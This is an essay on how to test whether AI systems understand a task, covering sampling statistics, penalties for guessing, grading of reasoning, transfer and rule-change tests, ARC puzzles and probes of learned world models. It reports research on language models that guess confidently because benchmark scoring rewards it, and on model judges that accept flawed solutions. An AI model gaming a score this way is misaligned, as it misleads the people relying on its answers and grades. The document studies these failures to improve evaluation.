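Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding as giving satisfactory answers over a scope, which is a set of questions, each with a probability. "Arithmetic" is too vague to be a scope, since we expect more of a prize-winning mathematician than of a schoolchild. Each answer gets a score between 0 (ridiculous) and 1. A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer is negligible, such as below 1 in 1,000.

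The rule against ridiculous answers exists because a good average can hide terrible mistakes. We would hesitate to say that a pharmacist understands doses if she gets 99 prescriptions right and then hands out a thousand times the correct amount. The definition allows ordinary wrong answers. It also allows "I don't know", which is a bad answer to 1 + 1 but a good one to an unsolved problem. Leyton-Brown and Shoham apply the same definition to people and machines and think looking inside either would add nothing. In 2024 they judged that language models met the definition only in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities.

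Most scopes contain too many questions to ask them all, so testers have to pick some at random. If a system fails 1% of the questions in a scope, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen questions in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. A tester therefore needs 299 straight passes to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If she decides in advance to allow one failure, she needs 473 questions. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, she needs 2,995 straight passes.

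Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting the limit on the rate of ridiculous answers by deciding how many questions the system should get through without one. To have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, the system must give ridiculous answers at a rate of about 1 in 2,000 or lower. Seeing no ridiculous answers in 1,000 questions is not enough to establish this, but seeing none in 10,000 is. Estimating the average score takes fewer questions. If a system averages 0.9 on 1,000 questions, the tester can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.87. If people have to judge the answers, at perhaps $10 each, a 10,000-question test costs $100,000, and the tester has to repeat it whenever developers retrain the model.

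They argue that explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. Suppose half of a scope is multiplication and half is literature, and the system explains its procedure for multiplying. If the procedure is correct, the tester can give credit for all the multiplication questions without asking them, and ask only about literature. In their example, each literature question then replaces about four questions from the whole scope when estimating the average, and about two when ruling out ridiculous answers.

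This works only if the system used the procedure it gave and would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge both assumptions and ask for the procedure in an unambiguous form, such as program code or an equation. They show why with a puzzle they gave ChatGPT in 2023. Event B happened during event A, and event C started after A started and ended before B ended. Which started first, B or C? The information given does not settle it, but ChatGPT confidently argued that B did and, after a hint, that C did.

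These sample sizes apply only to the kind of question the tester sampled, so 299 correct two-digit sums would not show that a system can add three-digit numbers. The definition has a related problem when the scope contains only familiar questions. A system using a shortcut that gets 95% of them right easily beats a passing grade of 0.7, so it counts as understanding them unless too many of its mistakes are ridiculous. Leyton-Brown and Shoham require a scope to include natural rewordings of its questions, which would stop shortcuts that rely on wording but not those that rely on other cues, such as a tag in the corner of a picture.

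### Grading that rewards guessing

The way a test is scored can also encourage lucky guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined worked this way. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions with four options. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets about ten right, and scores about 70, although it can reliably answer no more questions than the first and has given about 30 wrong answers.

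Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns it, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

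With a threshold of 0.25, the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point, and the guessing model's advantage disappears. Its 10 lucky answers earn 10 points and its 30 wrong ones lose 10, so both models score 60. With a threshold of 0.75, the guessing model would score −20. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, use such penalties, and the American SAT once did.

The same problem arises in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding a model only for correct answers can encourage it to guess, and proposes a reward that also depends on how well the model's stated confidence matches its results. Neither change deals with shortcuts, because a system that uses them may be both confident and usually right.

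### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Teachers ask students to show their working partly to catch errors that cancel out. Language models often write out their reasoning too, so testers can mark it as well as the answer. (The written reasoning may not be what actually produced the answer, which is a separate problem.)

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) scored reasoning separately from final answers in 2,100 attempts at mathematics problems. Its guidelines for human graders give up to seven points for covering the standard steps of a solution and three for the right answer, with deductions for faults such as going round in circles. The models gave the right answer in 996 attempts. In 66 of these (6.63%), the reasoning scored 3 or less, and the study suggests that these were "lucky guesses". Some may have been, but a scheme based on standard steps could also give a low score to a valid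 solution that took an unusual route.

A solution can contain a mistake and still give sound support for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct answer and at least one error in the reasoning. In eight, the model had corrected the error or had made it while exploring an idea. Seven had errors only in side remarks, and seven had slips in calculation too small to affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two. One of these was for a problem about a model of a violin, which asked, among other things, whether a certain quantity rises or falls when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The argument was unsound, but the mute's extra mass does lower that quantity, so the answer was right. Two cases are too few to show how common such failures are. But someone who saw only the final answer would have had no sign of the error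 in any of the 24 solutions.

People take a long time to mark reasoning, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. These judges can give too much weight to a correct answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three of them on 720 mathematics solutions, some of them altered. When the researchers put errors into the steps but left the final answer correct, the judges accepted the solutions almost as often as before.

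When the researchers changed only the final number, two of the judges accepted far fewer solutions (18% and 34%), while the third still accepted 71%. The researchers then carried the wrong number through the whole solution. This made more of the reasoning wrong, but the same two judges accepted more of these solutions (25% and 54%). They seem to have been checking mainly whether the final number agreed with the working above it.

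*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports tests in which model judges graded solutions with the right answer but with steps missing or in the wrong order. One judge solved the problem itself, got the same answer, and gave full marks without examining the jumbled steps. Another checked the solution line by line and noted that it was in reverse order, but said this did not affect the answer and also gave full marks.

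Models make similar allowances when they grade people's work. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student found the correct area of a shape but left out several steps that the marking scheme required. Google's Gemini filled in the missing algebra itself and gave full credit, while the human grader marked only what was on the page. In another case, a student checked the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general rule, and left a term out of the final sum. Gemini identified both mistakes but gave 10 marks out of 14, while the human grader gave 5.

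### Whether understanding can come by luck

Philosophers have also asked whether someone can come to understand something by luck. Most think that this kind of luck rules out knowledge. If a person looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right, she has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is.

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding. He imagined someone who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Kvanvig thinks she understands this history even if her information is true only by luck, because she grasps how the facts fit together. Stephen Grimm disagreed in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006), arguing that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can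 rule it out in the same way.

Duncan Pritchard takes a position between them. Suppose a woman finds her house burned down and asks a man in a fire officer's uniform why. The man is on his way to a costume party, and he makes up a story about faulty wiring that happens to be true. Pritchard says that she does not understand why the house burned down. Now suppose she asks a real fire officer but could easily have asked one of several partygoers in the same uniform. Pritchard says that she does understand in this case, though she was too lucky to count as knowing.

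On the functional view, it matters whether someone was lucky in a single answer or in gaining a lasting ability. The student who guessed 11 posts has no method for the next fence. Another student might pick one of two textbooks at random, happen to get the one without mistakes, and learn from it how to work out the number of posts for any fence. She can use the method without luck, even though she was lucky to learn it. Similarly, neural network training usually starts from random parameters, so a network may learn a general rule partly by luck. This luck does not count against the network if it can apply the rule to new cases.

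This puts the functional view closer to Kvanvig's view than to Pritchard's or Grimm's. The woman who believed the partygoer may be able to do everything she could have done after hearing the same explanation from a real fire officer: say how the wiring started the fire, work out that new wiring would have prevented it, and spot the same danger in another house. If she can, on the functional view she understands why her house burned down, even though she would be unwise to ask the same man about another fire.

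## Tests that change the conditions

Making the fence 60 metres long instead of 30 catches a student who has memorised the answer 11, but not one who has learned to divide and add one whenever a question mentions a fence. To catch her, the teacher could ask how many tablets a patient takes if he takes one at noon and another every 4 hours, with the last 28 hours after the first. The answer is 8, because there are 7 gaps between the tablets, just as 10 gaps in a fence make 11 posts. A student who knows why the fence needs the extra post has what she needs to solve the tablet problem too.

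### How to build a transfer test

The teacher should first write down the knowledge she wants to test, because it determines which changes to the question are fair. Here, it is that a row with something at both ends has one more item than it has gaps. A question about posts around a circular pond would not be a fair test of this, because the last gap ends at the first post, so there are as many posts as gaps. A student who gives one post too many may understand straight fences but never have thought about closed loops.

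Then she should change one condition and keep everything else the same. The tablet question changes the topic but still takes only one easy division. If the patient took a tablet every 0.35 hours for 8.4 hours, a wrong answer might be due to the decimals rather than the new topic.

It is hard to judge by eye whether two questions are equally difficult, so the teacher can give both to people who certainly know about posts and gaps. If they get 95% of fence questions right but only 85% of tablet questions, the tablet version is harder even for people who have the knowledge. If a language model's score then falls from 95% to 60%, about ten of the 35 points lost may be due to the harder question. This is only a rough estimate, because different things are hard for people and models. The same check also reveals badly worded questions, because people who know the rule will get them wrong too.

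She also has to allow for chance. If a model gets 95 of 100 familiar questions right and 90 of 100 changed ones, the gap is 5 points with a standard error of about 3.7, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the standard error falls to about 1.2, and the same gap is unlikely to be luck.

The score after the change matters as well as the size of the drop. If a model falls to 60% on questions where guessing would score almost nothing, it has lost a lot, but much of what it learned has carried over.

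### People who miss the connection

When researchers check a test by giving it to people, they assume that those who have the knowledge will use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) that people often don't. They used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. About 10% of people think of this without help.

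In one experiment, participants first memorised three stories. One was about a general who wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a whole army would set off the mines, so he sends small groups down all the roads to arrive at the same time. About 90% of participants solved the tumour problem when told that one of the stories might help, compared with only about 20% without this hint. The groups of participants were small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

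Both groups already knew the story about converging forces, so the people given the hint learned only that the story was relevant. To pass without a hint, a person has to notice that old knowledge applies and then apply it, and most people didn't notice.

A model that fails an unprompted test may likewise lack the knowledge or have missed the connection, and repeating the test with a hint can help tell which. The unprompted failure alone isn't fair evidence that the model understands less than people do. The result without a hint still matters because a doctor, for example, has to work out for herself which parts of her training apply to a patient.

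### New names, numbers and irrelevant sentences

The mildest changes alter the details of a question but not the method for solving it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made such changes to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. They kept the numbers in roughly the original range so that the arithmetic would be no harder, and made sure the answers were still whole numbers.

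Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, and changing the numbers made more. The researchers also wrote versions with an extra sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant sentence |
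|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The drops for new names and numbers are mostly small and may not be real. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so o1-preview's fall to 92.7% could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for most models, but they treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. They concede that the drops are not significant if one also allows for chance in that score, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025.

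Accuracy drops much more when an irrelevant sentence is added to the question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The researchers then put eight worked solutions in the prompt, all to versions of the same question with different numbers and no irrelevant sentence. This didn't help much for most of the models they tried it on.

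Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models match a question to solution steps they have seen in training instead of reasoning formally. That fits the kiwi question, since school questions that mention small or damaged fruit usually expect the pupil to subtract it. But some of the other questions are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated food and answered $39. Many people would probably do the same, assuming the question mentions the donation for a reason. The study includes no results from schoolchildren, so we can't say how much of the drop comes from questions that would mislead people too.

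The researchers also tried adding sentences that affect the answer. In one example, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, for a total of $31. If the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and if there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10, it costs $18. These versions are harder for anybody, so a lower score on them is not evidence of poor transfer. Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra condition and 41.8% with two. But o1-preview did about as well on the longer questions as on the short ones, scoring 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% with zero, one and two extra conditions.

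These scores come from 2024 models and don't show how current models would do. The method is still useful because a tester can use a template to generate as many versions of a question as she wants, then check whether a model that gets one version right also gets the others right.

### New rules

A tester can also change the rules of a task and tell the model the new rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks that language models were already good at, including addition.

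We normally write numbers in base 10, where we carry when a column reaches ten. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so 47 + 36 is 84 instead of 83. The units 7 and 6 make thirteen, which is one nine and four more, so we write 4 and carry 1. The next column is then 4 + 3 + 1, which makes 8. Someone who understands carrying can do this sum after being told only that base 9 carries at nine.

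If a model gets this wrong, it may have ignored the instruction about base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question to each task to check that the model had not ignored the new rule. These are four of the tasks.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | What number comes next? (In base 9, 20 follows 18) |
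| Running or writing a program | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | Run a much simpler program |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Where do the knights and bishops start? |
| Writing code that draws an object | Upright | Upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top of the picture |

The models, including GPT-4, did consistently worse under the changed rules. Some models' accuracy on addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the checks, so it had generally taken in the new rule but couldn't apply it as well as the old one. When asked for an upside-down house, it flipped the line but left the house upright. The models still did better than chance on most tasks under the new rules, so some of their ability had transferred.

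Unlike the participants who got no hint about the general, the models were told exactly what to apply. A better explanation for their failures might be that the changed tasks are harder. Wu and colleagues admit that base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

But difficulty doesn't explain why all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Programmers often use 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11, so the models did better in the bases they had probably seen more often. Similarly, when the researchers changed a guitar's tuning and asked where to put the fingers for a chord, GPT-4 did best with drop D, an alternative tuning that many guitarists use. Comparing two changed conditions gives stronger evidence than the drop from base 10 alone, because it separates how familiar a rule is from how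 far it departs from the usual one.

Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems, but it remained substantial for bases 9, 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues think people could adapt to such changes given enough time, though they didn't test this.

Some rule changes are easier to handle than they look. For a logic task, the researchers replaced words to make the premises false, so a statement about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the familiar problem without reasoning from the false premises. The researchers suggest this as a reason why scores on that task stayed fairly high. A musician does something similar when playing a tune in a new key by recalling it in the old one and shifting each note, an extra step that makes the task harder.

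Wu and colleagues also found that better results under the usual rules tended to go with better results under the changed ones, across both models and questions. An ordinary test score is therefore some evidence of transfer, even if it exaggerates how much there is. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can both contribute to the same answer. The poor results with unfamiliar symbols in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggest that later models still had some difficulty with transfer.

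### Rules the solver has to find

In another kind of test, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The computer scientist François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

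ConceptARC is a set of easier puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept appears in many arrangements, so a solver who understands it should succeed in all of them. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They asked each model for the finished grid and the rule in words, and marked both.

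The study's title refers to a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on one occasion under the limits that apply then. A pianist who can play a piece well may play it badly when she is tired.

The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with a number standing for each colour. In this form, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, while people, who saw pictures, got 73%. The models' stated rules were less impressive. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and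 take the second smallest, which gave the right answer.

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. A tester could expose Gemini's rule by swapping the numbers that stand for the colours. The swap could change the order of the shapes, but it wouldn't affect someone who removes the top and bottom objects.

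The comparison with people has weaknesses. About 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and people might also have used patterns in the numbers if they had seen numbers instead of pictures. A stated rule also may not be the one that produced the answer, although Beger and colleagues found that rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. When they ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, all three rules fell into the same category in only slightly more than half of the cases. The 27% is therefore o3's overall rate of giving such rules, and doesn't show which puzzles it understood.

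With pictures, the results went the other way. Even when it could write and run programs, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, for example, so they could find the right rule and still produce the wrong grid. Judging the models only by accuracy would overrate them on grids given as numbers and underrate them on grids given as pictures.

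Because ConceptARC has been public since 2023, its puzzles may be in newer models' training data. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate new puzzles and made 100 for each concept. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected 6.2% because the rule was inconsistent or the examples left it ambiguous. An independent person could then name the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles.

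Each new puzzle has ten test grids for the same rule, so the researchers could measure how consistently a model applied it. They tested open-weight reasoning models, which are not the strongest available. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, with 83.3% on puzzles about centres and only 33.3% on counting. But every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model either applied a rule perfectly or didn't have it at all, a model that got 63.5% of the grids right would also get all ten grids right in 63.5% of the puzzles. If its correct answers were scattered at random, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635 to the tenth power). The actual figure is between the two, so the best model seems to apply some rules reliably, but there seem to be many more that it has only partly worked out or sometimes applies wrongly. A test with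 one grid per puzzle would not have distinguished the rules it applies reliably from the others.

### Games without instructions

The latest version of ARC provides no examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes a collection of simple computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys, and in some games can click on a cell, but gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and draw only on very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and fall, or that one thing can be inside another.

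This is an extreme transfer test because the knowledge that should carry over is very general and almost everything else is new. That makes a success impressive, but it also makes a failure hard to trace to any one cause.

The designers tried to keep the games different from existing video games and from each other. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is weak because a program that plays both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. It could be 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined only if those were longer than necessary or the games were practically the same.

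Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, which doesn't imply that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level, testers divide the human number of actions (roughly the median among people who finished the level) by the model's number and square the result. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets (10/20)², or 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A model that finished only the first three levels of every such game, with twice as many actions as people, would score 25% × 6/15, or 10%. So a score of 0.50% doesn't mean that a model wins one game in 200.

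Anthropic's Opus 4.6 achieved that result, the best when the test came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on one set-up, the Standard harness, and 99.9% on another, the Provider Adapter. The model had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed it writing down how a game worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand.

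A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model has at each turn. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to save. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

The choice of harness makes a great difference. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is misleading because the two scores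 came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra has the same parameters in both set-ups, so the 37-point gap can't come from anything it learned in training. The adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, adds memory but no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot all their thoughts after every move and had only a notebook would play badly, and we would blame their memory before we said they couldn't understand games. I would therefore credit the 99.9% score to the model and its memory together, rather than dismiss it as the work of the software. Someone who uses Astra without that memory shouldn't expect the same score.

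A harness that contained a strategy would be a different case. Before the release, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tried them on others. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. Much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people who designed the strategy. A useful way to tell the cases apart is to test whether a harness helps on many games that its builders have never seen. Astra's near-perfect average on games that ARC Prize keeps off the public web suggests that the adapter helps on such games.

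### Whether the change is new to the model

A changed question is no longer new to a model that has been trained on it. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so a developer could produce any number of questions with irrelevant sentences and train a model to ignore them. A higher score would then show that the model had learned to handle this trick, and the tester would need to find another. Such training may not help much with different questions. When the researchers trained the model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra condition, it got slightly better at other questions of that kind and worse at questions with two.

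Keeping test questions secret helps, but not if they closely resemble public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. The secret puzzles would then be much like those the model had trained on. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. For the third version, the foundation made the secret games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

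Outsiders usually can't check what a leading model was trained on, because its developer doesn't disclose the data. Wu and colleagues could not rule out that their models' training data included plenty of base 9 arithmetic or pictures of upside-down houses. ARC Prize's scores also can't show how much Astra's training involved games like those in the test.

Hidden familiarity with the material can raise a model's score, so it gives us a reason to doubt successes but not failures. Astra's 62.7% would mean less if it had practised similar games, but the fall in base 9 would count at least as strongly against the models if they had practised base 9. Extra difficulty can lower a score, so it gives us a reason to doubt failures instead.

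Researchers who train a model themselves know everything it has seen, so they can say exactly what is new in a test. Mondorf and colleagues trained two models from scratch on puzzles from their generator, and the models scored 17.6% and 7.4% on the new puzzles. But models like these are so much weaker than the leading systems that the results may not apply to those systems.

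## Whether a system has learned the underlying rule

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of what a system has learned. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that has learned nothing about the board and picks columns at random will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end.

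We can set a new task that also depends on the number of discs in each column, such as saying which column has the most. Or we can examine the program's internal computation for anything that keeps count of the discs. Either method would quickly show that this program lacks the underlying rule, but both are harder to apply to a neural network, and they can lead to different conclusions.

### Taxi routes with detours

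Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan without ever showing them a map. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network, trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of the new trips it attempted. This result suggests, but does not prove, that the network had worked out the street map.

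The researchers then added detours. At each turn, there was a set chance that they would replace the network's choice with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. A driver with a map would plan again from the new position. But the network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when the chance of a detour was 1% per turn, and to 8% when it was 10%. The training routes had roughly 40 directions each, so at 1% only about a third of routes would include a detour. The 30-point fall suggests that a single detour was often enough to make the network fail.

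Another network, trained on random walks through the city, did much better. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns, 74% of its routes were still valid. But when two routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the network allowed the same onward routes only about half the time, though it should always have done so. When the researchers drew a map to fit its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

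### From orbits to forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's laws. Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be, but Newton's also give the forces that keep it in orbit and apply to much more than planets.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and turned each into a list of positions at regular intervals. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect, scoring above 0.9999 on a standard measure with a maximum of 1.

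Next they changed the task. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers gave the network further training on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and asked it for the force at the others. Its answers were poor.

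To find out what law the answers implied, the researchers retrained the network on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems, this time asking only for the size of the force. They then had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces | Does distance matter? |
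|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple program that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

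This comparison is a little unfair because the network received only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the planet's motion. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in several ways. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move. The force this network implied did shrink with distance, but as m₁ ÷ e^r.

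The five formulas themselves are weaker evidence. A formula search always returns something, so we would also expect strange and inconsistent formulas if the network's forces were simply inaccurate. The formulas don't show that the network contained five different laws.

Force is also only one quantity, and the network might have been unusually bad at predicting it, so the researchers made up 100 small data sets in which the answer was some other simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a copy of the network on each and checked how it filled in the missing answers. A network that organised orbits by those quantities would give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states, and often gave similar answers for states that were far apart.

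The researchers found something similar with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones. But when the researchers trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move but had lost much of the rest.

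### A network that learns clock arithmetic

A failure on a new task doesn't show what the network contains, so some researchers examine its internal workings. The clearest case of a learned rule comes from small networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Freeborn trained a small network on addition modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs. The network soon got nearly all of the training pairs right but kept failing on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%.

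Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Queloz and Beckmann, it was discovered when a researcher went on holiday and left a network training.

As with the table of sums from 0 to 99, a high score on unseen pairs doesn't show how a network gets them right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of one of these networks and found that it treats numbers as angles. On a clock face the numbers are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. A full turn leads back to the start, so the sum lands at 60°, the position of 2, which is the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

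The network still has to turn the angle back into a number. Suppose it scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 60°. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score more than 0.998, so a tiny error could produce the wrong answer.

The network solves this by using several circles, each with a different spacing between the numbers. On a second circle, for example, the numbers might be 90° apart. This separates 2 from its neighbours, but 6 and 10 land in the same place as 2 because they are one and two full turns away. Adding the scores from the two circles distinguishes 2 from all of these numbers.

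| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

The remaining answers score 0 or less. The lead of 2 over its nearest rival has grown from 0.13 to 1.13.

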